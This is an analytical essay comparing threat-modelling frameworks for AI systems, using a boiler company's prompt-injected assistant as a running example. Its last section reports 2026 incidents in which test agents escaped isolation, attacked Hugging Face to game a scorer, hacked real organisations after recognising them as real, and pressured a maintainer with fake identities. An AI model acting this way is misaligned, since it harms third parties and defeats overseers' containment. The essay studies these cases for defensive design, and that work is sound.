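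For a lawmaker, the larger limitation is that SAFE-AI ties its controls to a list of 40 threats, which leaves out some of the harms it mentions elsewhere. It reproduces NIST's 12 risks of generative AI, but none of the 40 entries covers help with weapons, false statements presented with confidence, or sexual images made without consent, which are all among those risks. Fairness and reliability are outside the stated scope, although one entry covers bias. SAFE-AI is intended for security and AI professionals and their technical managers. It therefore connects engineers with the government assessors who check whether a system meets existing requirements, but it doesn't help legislators decide what to require.

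The descriptions of remaining risk come closest to what a policymaker needs. An official can learn from them which risks the agency will still have to accept, transfer or manage after its engineers have applied the controls. But the descriptions do not quantify those risks, and a senior official has to decide whether to authorise the system. SAFE-AI leaves that step largely unchanged.

### Attack Flow

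Attack Flow is a language and drawing tool for describing incidents that have already happened. It comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at MITRE. An analyst draws an incident as a sequence of actions, joined by the conditions that made each next step possible. In *Attack Flow*, Cunningham and Robbins (2026) announced the tool's fourth version on 30 July 2026. This version supports ATLAS, so analysts can use the same names for attacks on AI as in SAFE-AI.

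The centre developed the new version with companies such as Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Fortinet. It can produce a first draft from a report or a web page, which the analyst checks against the evidence. Labels on the drawing show which actions the defenders detected and which weaknesses they have repaired. The tool can display the incident in several ways for different readers. Cunningham and Robbins write that an investigator needs the whole sequence, the head of a security programme needs to see gaps in the defences, and an executive needs a short account of what happened, why it matters and what comes next.

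For the boiler company, the drawing would begin with the burglar's email and the model's request for another customer's record. It would then show the condition that the lookup tool can read every record, followed by the record entering the prompt and the assistant sending its reply. The version for presentations keeps the conditions as well as the actions, so the director could see the same weak point as the engineer. This is an advantage over ATHI, which has no place for conditions.

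MITRE wants Attack Flow diagrams to work for people outside the security team. *Using Attack Flow for CTI* (Haase, 2025) shows how to present a single flow, for a software flaw known as ToolShell, to technical colleagues, risk managers and decision makers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* advises keeping technical jargon and raw data in the background for executives and stating the impact in financial terms.

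Executives and lawmakers need different information, though. The boiler company's director can order the developers to restrict the tool, and mainly needs to know that it matters and what it will cost. A lawmaker can't give that order, and can't tell from one company's drawing how common the fault is. A figure for the company's losses may also leave out the homeowner's, and the incident might cost the company almost nothing if the public never learns how the burglar got the code.

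The centre also suggests using the drawings to argue for new staff, tools or controls. That is a legitimate use, but a drawing made to win a budget is weaker evidence than one made to establish what happened. In the latest version, when a drawing has gaps, a machine-learning model suggests techniques that often occur with those already in it. This can help an investigator decide where to look, but if the analyst adds a suggestion without confirming it, an executive may later read a guess as part of the record.

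Cunningham and Robbins describe what each reader needs but do not report testing whether the drawings help readers make better decisions. SAFE-AI does not include such a test either.

### What is known about how officials use threat models

There appears to be no published study of how lawmakers or regulators use threat models, or of whether a threat model has ever improved a law. Researchers have mostly studied people who make threat models or might do so. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers of open-source software. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) is based on interviews with 23 researchers who work on threat models centred on people.

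The closest study is *The Battle for New York*, in which Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling in 2017 to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, the part of the city government that protects the city's computer systems. Eighteen were technicians, and the others worked in roles such as leadership, policy compliance and administration.

Participants learned Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy. Each person states an objective, finds the one asset on which everything else depends, works out what that asset needs, and considers who or what could take it away. The hour-long class used the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* as its first example. Participants then applied the method to their own jobs, which took 37 minutes on average.

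Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a digital security tool, such as a firewall or a server, as the central asset. Four of six people in supporting roles chose something else, such as relationships, funding or policies. Their remedies differed too. Two of the leaders realised that their work depended on personal relationships that could end with a change of staff, and recommended turning informal agreements into formal ones, such as a written agreement with law enforcement agencies to share threat information.

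Using the same method, some people therefore proposed fixes while others proposed something close to a duty. This supports the idea that both groups could learn a common method, but it also suggests that they would write different documents with it. The numbers are too small to establish how much of the difference was due to people's jobs.

After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants said they used the method regularly. Over 120 days, defences they had designed blocked 541 attempted intrusions and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. But the participants were volunteers who defend computers and don't make law, and two of the organisation's own leaders judged their plans. Stevens and colleagues also taught only one method, because the staff had little time, so they couldn't compare it with another.

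The evidence is better on what gets a legislator's attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received, at random, a story, expert information or only background about the organisation that sent the email. The researchers recorded who followed links to further material, registered for an online seminar or attended it.

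*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment with legislators in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Compared with background information alone, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI responded more than others.

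This supports part of Miessler's argument for ATHI. Stories do interest legislators, even in a technical subject. But Miessler also claims that a simple story works better than facts and figures, and the difference between 34% and 28% gives that claim little support. The experiment also measured only engagement, not whether legislators who click on a story about a wrongful arrest go on to support a good law, a useless one or none.

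### A test that would settle it

A fair test would measure decisions. Researchers could recruit legislative staff and regulators, describe the burglar's attack to all of them, and randomly assign each person a format. One group would get the engineer's table, another the ATHI version, and a third both, with the connections between them marked. Everyone would choose from the same list of measures, within a fixed budget. The list should include measures that sound sensible but would fail, such as compulsory email filters.

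It is hard to decide which choice is better. Engineers could judge whether a measure would have stopped the attack, but they have no special authority on whether its cost is fair to a small company. Separate judges should therefore rate effectiveness and fairness, without knowing which format led to each choice. Using real cases would also help, because researchers could check some answers against what happened. For example, the technical flaws in ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's agents, are known.

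Engineers should take part as well. Some would receive a general duty to protect customers' records, and others the same duty with a link to a named control. The researchers could then count how many in each group restricted the lookup tool. To test for false precision, they could give half the officials a risk score of 20 out of 25 and tell the other half only that the risk was serious, then see whether the score made officials more confident without improving their choices.

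A shared framework would be worth maintaining if the connected version led both groups to better choices than either format alone. If officials did just as well with the ATHI version, and engineers with their own table, the connections would be useful mainly to auditors. Judging by the sessions in New York, such an exercise could fit into an hour, though it would be harder to recruit busy officials for an hour than to get them to click once.

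## Does AI need threat modelling methods of its own?

The boiler company's team could add prompt injection to the examples in an ordinary method, such as a data flow diagram and STRIDE, and use that to look for the burglar's path. Or it could use a method made for AI, such as MAESTRO or ThreatFinderAI. Specialists disagree about whether AI needs its own methods.

One side argues that AI systems are software, with inputs, permissions and owners like any other, so a team that asks Shostack's four questions needs only current examples of what can go wrong. The burglar's case supports this view, because the best fix was to restrict what the lookup tool could read, and security engineers have restricted access this way for decades.

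Others argue that because a model learns its behaviour from data, it faces threats that methods for hand-written code will miss. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) argues that applications built on language models need "a new or adapted" method because the same input can produce different outputs. It adds that existing tools require a lot of manual work and do not cover threats specific to language models.

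The two sides differ little if existing methods can be "adapted" for AI. A threat modelling method has a procedure (draw the system, ask about each part, decide what to do) and a list of threats to ask about. Few people deny that the list needs additions for AI. The two sides still disagree about whether a team using an ordinary procedure with a longer list would miss threats that an AI-specific procedure would find.

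### The argument before ChatGPT

In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought together security staff, AI researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss how weaknesses in AI relate to ordinary ones. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report four differences:

1. An AI weakness usually comes from the way training data and the training algorithm interact. Developers may be unable to predict it before they have trained the model, and they can't test every input afterwards.
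2. A repair may require retraining, which is expensive and can make the model worse at its normal work. Sometimes no repair is possible.
3. A weakness may disappear when the developer next updates the model, or exist only in one customer's adapted copy. Attacks and fixes may therefore fail to carry over from one version to another.
4. People disagree about what counts as a weakness. Someone in sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system without meaning to attack it.

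The participants nevertheless saw no reason for separate processes. They thought the existing systems for recording, scoring and disclosing vulnerabilities were probably broad enough for many AI weaknesses. But they warned companies not to give the work to existing security teams without extra training and resources. Several participants thought AI weaknesses had more in common with algorithmic bias than with ordinary software faults.

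The second and third differences mostly affect what happens after someone has found a weakness. The first is a greater problem for threat modelling at the design stage. But a team that assumes the model will obey any instruction does not have to predict exactly how the model will fail. Engineers often treat unreliable components this way.

Later events partly support the workshop's view. The flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio received a standard vulnerability record, although under a category whose usual remedy does not work on a prompt. But the workshop only collected opinions about how to manage known vulnerabilities and did not test any method of finding new ones.

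### What STRIDE missed in ordinary software

If people using STRIDE overlook a threat to an AI system, they may do so for reasons unrelated to AI. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many threats novices overlooked in ordinary software. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science used STRIDE to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two of the researchers decided which threats applied and marked the students' reports.

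Two standard measures summarise such results:

precision = correct threats listed / all threats listed

recall = correct threats listed / all threats that apply

In the first two years, ten teams listed an average of 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Their average precision was 0.81 and recall 0.36. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and permission controls, and their recall was 0.31. The first ten teams found only 1.8 correct threats an hour, even excluding the time spent writing them up.

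Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team's confidence in its list is a poor guide to whether the list is complete.

The participants were students using STRIDE for the first time, and experienced engineers may do better. The study also took its reference list from STRIDE's own threat trees, so it could measure how well the students applied the trees but not what the trees left out. A student who overlooked an attack such as prompt injection would not have been marked as missing a threat.

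A simple count also doesn't distinguish serious threats from trivial ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared industry practitioners using a technique that considers risk at the start of the analysis with others using one that considers it at the end. The first group found twice as many high-priority threats, though not at a faster rate. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A test that counted all threats equally could have favoured the second group.

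### A test on two vulnerable applications

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses two applications that programmers deliberately filled with weaknesses for security training, instead of relying on an expert's list. AzureGoat is a cloud application with 7 known weaknesses. VulnBank is an imitation bank with 63, of which 10 concern its AI customer support.

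They compared Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, with their own tool, ThreMoLIA. ThreMoLIA takes a data flow diagram and other project documents, retrieves relevant entries from collections such as STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists, and has a language model write the threats. In this test the model was GPT-5. An expert then decided whether at least one threat on each tool's list described each known weakness, or the condition that made it exploitable. The score was a form of recall:

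coverage = known weaknesses found / all known weaknesses

| Application | Tool and input | Found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some further documents | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more documents | 52 of 63 | 83% |
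| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |

Microsoft's tool found none of the 10 AI weaknesses, while ThreMoLIA's merged result included all of them. This shows only that a tool without AI threats in its library doesn't find AI weaknesses. Both sides of the dispute would have predicted that, so the result isn't strong evidence for an AI-specific method. Someone who thinks ordinary methods suffice would add the missing entries to the library and run the tool again, which Adamov and colleagues did not do.

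The rest of ThreMoLIA's lead has little to do with AI threats. On VulnBank, the merged result contains 23 more weaknesses than Microsoft's tool found, and 13 of those are ordinary. ThreMoLIA also did better on AzureGoat, where all 7 weaknesses are ordinary web and cloud faults. A likely explanation is that a language model, unlike a fixed library, can read a description of a system and apply general knowledge to it. That is a reason to use AI for threat modelling, but it doesn't show that AI systems need a special method.

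The diagram-only result, 46 against 35, is the fairest comparison on VulnBank, because the higher scores depended on extra documents. The merged score also draws on two configurations that the researchers ran three times each, whereas they ran Microsoft's tool once. They acknowledge that the two approaches differ in cost.

They also didn't count false alarms. A step in ThreMoLIA removes threats that a language model judges to be invented, and Adamov and colleagues treat the rest as valid even if they match no known weakness. They reason that there is no upper limit to the number of valid threats a system can face. They have a point, since a bank faces the threat of forged payments even if its defences against them are sound. But someone has to check every threat on the list. Suppose one tool lists 12 threats to the boiler company's assistant and finds 6 of its 10 weaknesses, while another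 lists 400 and finds 9. The second tool looks better on coverage alone, but at ten minutes per threat, the company would need almost 67 hours to check its list, compared with two hours for the first.

Other features of the design may have favoured ThreMoLIA. Its developers ran the test. The expert had to judge whether a threat matched a weakness that was worded differently, and could have been more generous to one tool if they knew which had produced the threat. Both applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included them. The researchers changed the applications' names to make them harder to identify, but GPT-5 might still have recognised their designs.

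### Three AI-specific methods at one company

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried methods that other researchers had designed. Their search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, from which they selected eight and then three:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets, such as data and models.
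- ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI, which the law firm used, looks up threats for the AI assets on a diagram.

They applied all three methods to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports, so it resembles the boiler company's assistant. They then checked which categories in OWASP's 2025 list for language models each method covered. One category, weaknesses in vector stores, did not apply.

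| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
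| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

A company that used all three methods would still have covered only four categories. The AI-as-a-Service framework did not identify prompt injection, even though the system reads text from outsiders. The AI threats in the framework come mainly from earlier research on attacks such as model extraction and training data reconstruction, so a method can be specific to AI and still be out of date.

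The gap in coverage of excessive agency is just as serious, because the fault that let the burglar obtain a key box code belongs to this category. A team that relied on one of these methods could miss a fault that an ordinary review of permissions would catch.

That comparison is hypothetical, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not apply plain STRIDE to the same system. Their results show gaps in three AI-specific methods but not how an ordinary method would have done. They looked only at the processes that used a language model and the data flowing directly in and out of them, so they may have missed some supply-chain threats. When it was unclear whether a threat matched a category, they counted the category as uncovered.

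Comparing the methods against the Top 10 may have favoured ThreatFinderAI, which takes some of its threats from the AI Exchange, a collection also published by OWASP. Any advantage was small, since ADMIn covered the same four categories.

"Coverage" also has a different meaning here. Adamov and colleagues counted individual known weaknesses, while Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues counted broad categories. A category counted as covered if the method found one relevant threat in it, however many others it missed. The 92% for ThreMoLIA and the four out of nine for ThreatFinderAI therefore can't be compared.

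Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods and gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, including one about the effort it would take to use regularly. They had read a report that described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list, but had not used any of the methods. Seeing the coverage scores may have influenced their ratings.

Their written comments are more informative. One staff member wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". This suggests that a list of AI threats helps a team that would otherwise have no such list. When asked what would make them adopt a method, staff requested checklists, short training sessions and a connection to the system they already use to track their work. Those requests fit an extension of ordinary practice at least as well as they fit a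 separate method.

### Can a language model do the work?

If ThreMoLIA's advantage came mainly from its language model, it matters how well such models do at threat modelling in general. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each, making 36 yes-or-no answers. Average accuracy rose from 63% when the models saw only the name of the threat to 71% when they also had worked examples and internet access.

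These figures are less impressive than they look, because 22 of the 36 reference answers are "no" and a program that always answered "no" would score 61%. The models often identified the direct effect of an attack but not what could follow. For example, they classed eavesdropping as information disclosure but usually left out spoofing and tampering, which an attacker could carry out by replaying the captured messages.

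Some of the errors are debatable, however. Every model classified impersonating part of the network as spoofing. The reference answer was only information disclosure, based on the harm to the user whose data the impostor receives. The models' answer is defensible under STRIDE's own definition of spoofing, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy accept that their reference answers may not be the only correct ones.

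Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, used the same six threats to test whether specialist training helps. They tried eight small models with public weights in 52 configurations and scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall, lowering the score for unusable answers. Models with extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently beat the general models. In the runs without random sampling, a general model scored highest, at 68.75%. Ticking every category for every threat would have scored 56%.

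Neither test covers the best models now available. The first used models from early 2025, and the largest model in the second has 8 billion parameters. Both tested only whether a model could label a threat that someone else had described. Neither tested whether it could find threats itself, which matters more because a team can tolerate a wrong label more easily than a missed threat.

*A Comparative Benchmark Study of LLM-Based Threat Elicitation Tools* (Van Landuyt, Mollaeefar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six tools based on language models find threats. It compared 56 threat models the tools produced for two systems with biometric login with four sets of threats from human novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. How a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's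 reasoning ability.

This result and ThreMoLIA's high coverage were measured against different standards, so they may not conflict. Training applications such as VulnBank contain well-known faults for teaching purposes, and a language model has probably read about most of them. Experts also list threats that depend on the details of a particular design. Or the benchmark may have been too strict, because software matched the threats by similarity of meaning and could have missed a correct threat described in unfamiliar words.

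People who use these tools may also accept their mistakes. In a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), 41 participants checked lists of threats for two scenarios, some with advice from a language model. The groups with the model's advice accepted more false threats, and everyone in them took the first advice it gave. But those groups also knew less about security, which could explain the difference. Because the pilot was also small, it is weak evidence that language models cause false alarms, but it does give later tests a reason to count them.

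### Whether the lists describe real attackers

An AI-specific method takes many of its threats from academic research. If researchers imagine attackers with unrealistic powers, the method will produce false alarms however well a team applies it. Musser and colleagues raised this concern, noting that many studies assume an attacker who can change individual pixels in the image a model receives.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access, such as the training data, the model and its outputs. They compared the answers with what six attacks require: poisoning, backdoors, inputs changed to cause an error, model copying, and two ways of learning about the training data.

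All six were possible at some of the respondents' companies, so a method that lists them covers realistic threats. But studies often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. Many studies of poisoning assumed the attacker controlled a larger share of the training data than companies allowed outsiders to reach, and many studies of model copying assumed more queries than an outsider could make. Companies typically let outsiders send queries to a model and see the outputs, or gave them no access.

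Newer experiments by Souly and colleagues complicate the finding about poisoning. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so a company could still be vulnerable even if outsiders control only a tiny percentage of its data.

The survey also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and it took place before most companies had connected language models to their own tools. We can therefore learn little from it about a company like the boiler firm, which rents its model and is mainly at risk from hostile text in an email. An attacker profile like the burglar's may help such companies more than a new method would, because it quickly rules out many of the threats on a research-based list.

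### What would settle the question

None of these tests separates the effect of a method's procedure from the effect of its list of threats. A better test would have three groups of engineers threat model the same systems. The first would use ordinary STRIDE, the second would use STRIDE with a page of current AI threats, and the third would use an AI-specific method with the same threats on its list. If the second and third groups did equally well, AI would need a new list of threats but no new procedure. If the third group found more, the gain would have to come from how the method has engineers draw the system or trace a path through it.

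Groups that use a language model should all use the same one. Otherwise, the test could repeat the problem with ThreMoLIA, where nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The test should also include a chatbot with no tools, an agent with many, a model that a company trained itself, and at least one application without AI. A method that does better on all of them, including the application without AI, is a better threat modelling method in general.

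Independent researchers should run the test, with no stake in any of the methods. They could plant new weaknesses in unpublished applications so that no model could have learned about them, and have judges mark the threats without knowing which group had listed them. For each group, they should report:

- how many weaknesses it found and missed, with the serious ones counted separately
- how many of its threats were false alarms
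- how many hours it spent, including the time needed to check the list

Such a test could show which method finds more threats, but not whether finding more prevents harm. A team may list a threat and never fix it, or fix one that no one would have exploited. To measure whether a method prevents incidents, a large company could randomly assign methods to its products and compare how many incidents each group has over a year.

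A study comparing the two methods would need many products. Suppose one in ten products suffers an incident each year under the ordinary method, and the AI-specific method halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than 400 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many AI products, so several would have to pool their results. At the 2022 workshop, participants from industry and government said they had no regular way to share information about attacks on AI. Until companies share it, researchers could count the flaws that outside testers find after each team has finished its threat model, instead of incidents. Such flaws are more common than incidents, so the study could be much smaller.

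## Is the model only a target, or also a source of threat?

A traditional threat model separates attackers from the system they attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, follows this pattern. The adversaries who might attack or misuse the agent include people who plant hostile content, suppliers of tampered software, insiders, and anyone who takes over an outside service the agent relies on. Some specialists now want to list the agent itself among the threat actors, because it can take harmful steps that no attacker requested.

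Suppose a customer of the boiler company wants a repair this week and the calendar is full. The assistant might cancel someone else's appointment to make room. Nobody has sent a hostile email, and the edit tool has worked as its developers intended, so a team that began by listing attackers would have none to list for this case.

A threat model can treat an agent as an actor without settling whether it has desires, because NIST already counts accidents and careless administrators among threats. Schneier (2026) calls an agent's unsanctioned actions "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

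### The case for the classical view

An agent can do only what its tools, permissions and network connections allow, and ordinary threat modelling examines all three. The same limit on the edit tool would stop the burglar and also keep the assistant from cancelling someone else's appointment on its own.

Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special authority. An agent that obeys instructions in a hostile email fits this description well, and the usual remedy is to give the program less authority.

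The classical view also keeps attention on the people who set the system up. A company that blames a rogue agent may be avoiding questions about why the agent had so much access. But engineers tend to restrict access where they expect abuse, and they often give broad access to components they trust, so someone who trusts the agent may never ask what it could do with its access.

### The case for the wider view

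The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, treats harmful actions outside an agent's intended scope as a central risk. According to its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, these actions can result from faulty instructions, hostile input, or errors that build up over many steps. Only hostile input requires an attacker. The brief adds that agents working inside an organisation can pose insider threats, which it defines to include unintentional harm.

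Even so, the brief concentrates on attacks, and many of the controls it recommends are familiar, such as isolation and limited permissions. It gives more support for adding the agent to the list of possible causes of harm than for replacing the usual defences.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes broadening what counts as a successful attack in a penetration test. In a conventional test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they managed to break into. Under the proposal, they would also succeed if they got the AI to behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose. For example, an assistant for security staff might read planted text and downgrade a serious alert, even though nobody has stolen a password or altered a database.

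Testers start by writing down objectives specific enough to check, such as "no serious incident may be closed without an analyst's confirmation". They work out which of the AI's behaviours affect each objective and who could influence those behaviours. Then they define what counts as failure and run the scenarios. They may have to repeat a scenario many times and report how often it ends in failure.

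The boiler company could adopt the objective that no appointment changes without the consent of the customer who holds it. A test based on this objective would reveal the problem with the edit tool. But Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as a security failure only if an adversary is involved. If the assistant cancelled the appointment without hostile influence, they would class it as a "non-security model failure" and leave it to quality assurance. Their proposal widens the definition of failure without adding the agent to the list of threat actors, though a team could easily use the same objectives to test both for attacks and for failures the agent causes on its own.

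*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", in which training gives an agent goals that differ from what people intended. It claims that no test before release can detect this threat because, by definition, the agent behaves correctly when tested. But real agents with unintended goals may not always behave correctly in tests. In the main incidents of 2026, agents misbehaved during tests.

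### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve hidden text. For many of these tests, OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access, and it had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

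Some agents got around the isolation, communicated with one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information.

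The agents were trying to cheat in the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the hidden text but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them. In their written reasoning, some agents described the attack as unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

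OpenAI's controls were already meant to address risks including uncontrolled network traffic, so a classical analysis had identified part of the threat. The mistake was to assume that the isolation would hold and that each agent would remain a separate problem. In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It also says basic measures such as least privilege and strong authentication are as important as ever.

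### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into fictional targets. Their prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

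In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It concluded in all four runs that the target was real, but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

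Two assumptions had failed: that the machines were offline, and that a test with only fictional data posed little risk. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which developers fail to make a model behave as they intend. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that these models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to discover an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Of the three cases, this one best supports the classical view, because someone could have found the open connection by checking the network before the tests.

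Anthropic's later findings complicate that explanation. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, the company's investigation found two recurring problems: the models discounted evidence that they were on the live internet and were willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real while the unreleased model stopped.

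### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Acting as agents, the models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

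In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

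AISI had assumed that the agents would use the internet only for what the task required. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. This case supports the wider view most strongly, because the agents were given internet access intentionally and did not escape from their test environment. A reviewer who compared their network access with the design would have found no discrepancy.

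AISI cautions that a faulty prompt made some tasks look impossible by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. It also notes that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI can't be sure when the agents recognised that their actions had real effects.

All three organisations were running hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an assistant for boiler repairs would behave. In its own later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

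### Can anyone list the whole attack surface?

Even if a team lists every part of its system, it can't list every use an agent might make of them. OpenAI's agents turned a service they had permission to use into a means of communication. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on ten other websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. An analyst would have had no reason to include that site in a diagram of OpenAI's test system.

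The number of possible routes also grows quickly. An agent with ten tools can choose from 30,240 sequences of five different tools (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6), not counting the different inputs it could give each one. A human attacker has the same choice of routes but can try only a few at a time, whereas hundreds of agents can explore them in parallel and share what they find. OpenAI warns that a team assessing weaknesses separately may miss the paths that combine them.

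A list of what the agent can reach and change is more manageable, because ten tools have ten sets of permissions regardless of the order in which the agent uses them. But the list is complete only if the barriers work, and OpenAI's barriers had flaws that nobody knew about. The team should therefore write down each barrier it relies on and ask what the agent could reach if that barrier failed.

Testing can reveal some of the missing routes. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the behaviours behind the incident in a simulation with publicly available models. With enough computing power, an automated auditor could also produce similar behaviours from general descriptions. But the researchers already knew which behaviours to describe, whereas a team testing a new agent would have to guess.

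### Assuming misbehaviour and limiting its consequences

AISI concludes that evaluators should "assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit" and limit the possible consequences in advance. For agents in general, the Frontier Model Forum recommends controls outside the model's reasoning, where no text in the prompt can override them. OpenAI adds that each control needs independent backup. Two controls that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one flaw may defeat both if they depend on the same service.

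These limits make agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission only while a task needs it, but an agent that updates a calendar from someone's inbox needs the same permission every day. If the boiler company's assistant can edit only the record of the customer who is writing, it can't rearrange the day's visits when an engineer is ill. That might be the most valuable work it could do, and staff would have to do it instead.

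Tighter controls also have drawbacks for developers. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access in a test, which may make some tests less realistic. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its controls, and reports significant costs and delays to its research.

One easy measure is to give the agent an acceptable way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model had accidentally made its own task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model tried eight times to exit but couldn't, and then looked for other ways to finish. The boiler company could let its assistant tell the customer that no appointment is free and pass them to a member of staff.

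### What changes on the map

| Part of the analysis | Agent as a component | Agent as an actor |
|---|---|---|
| Where a path starts | Text from an outsider | Also an ordinary task with no hostile text |
| Assumption about the model | It follows any instruction it reads. | It may take any action its tools allow. |
| Records of its actions | They help to investigate an attack. | The agent must not be able to change them. |
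| Other agents | Separate parts of the system | Possible partners, wherever two agents can leave text for each other |
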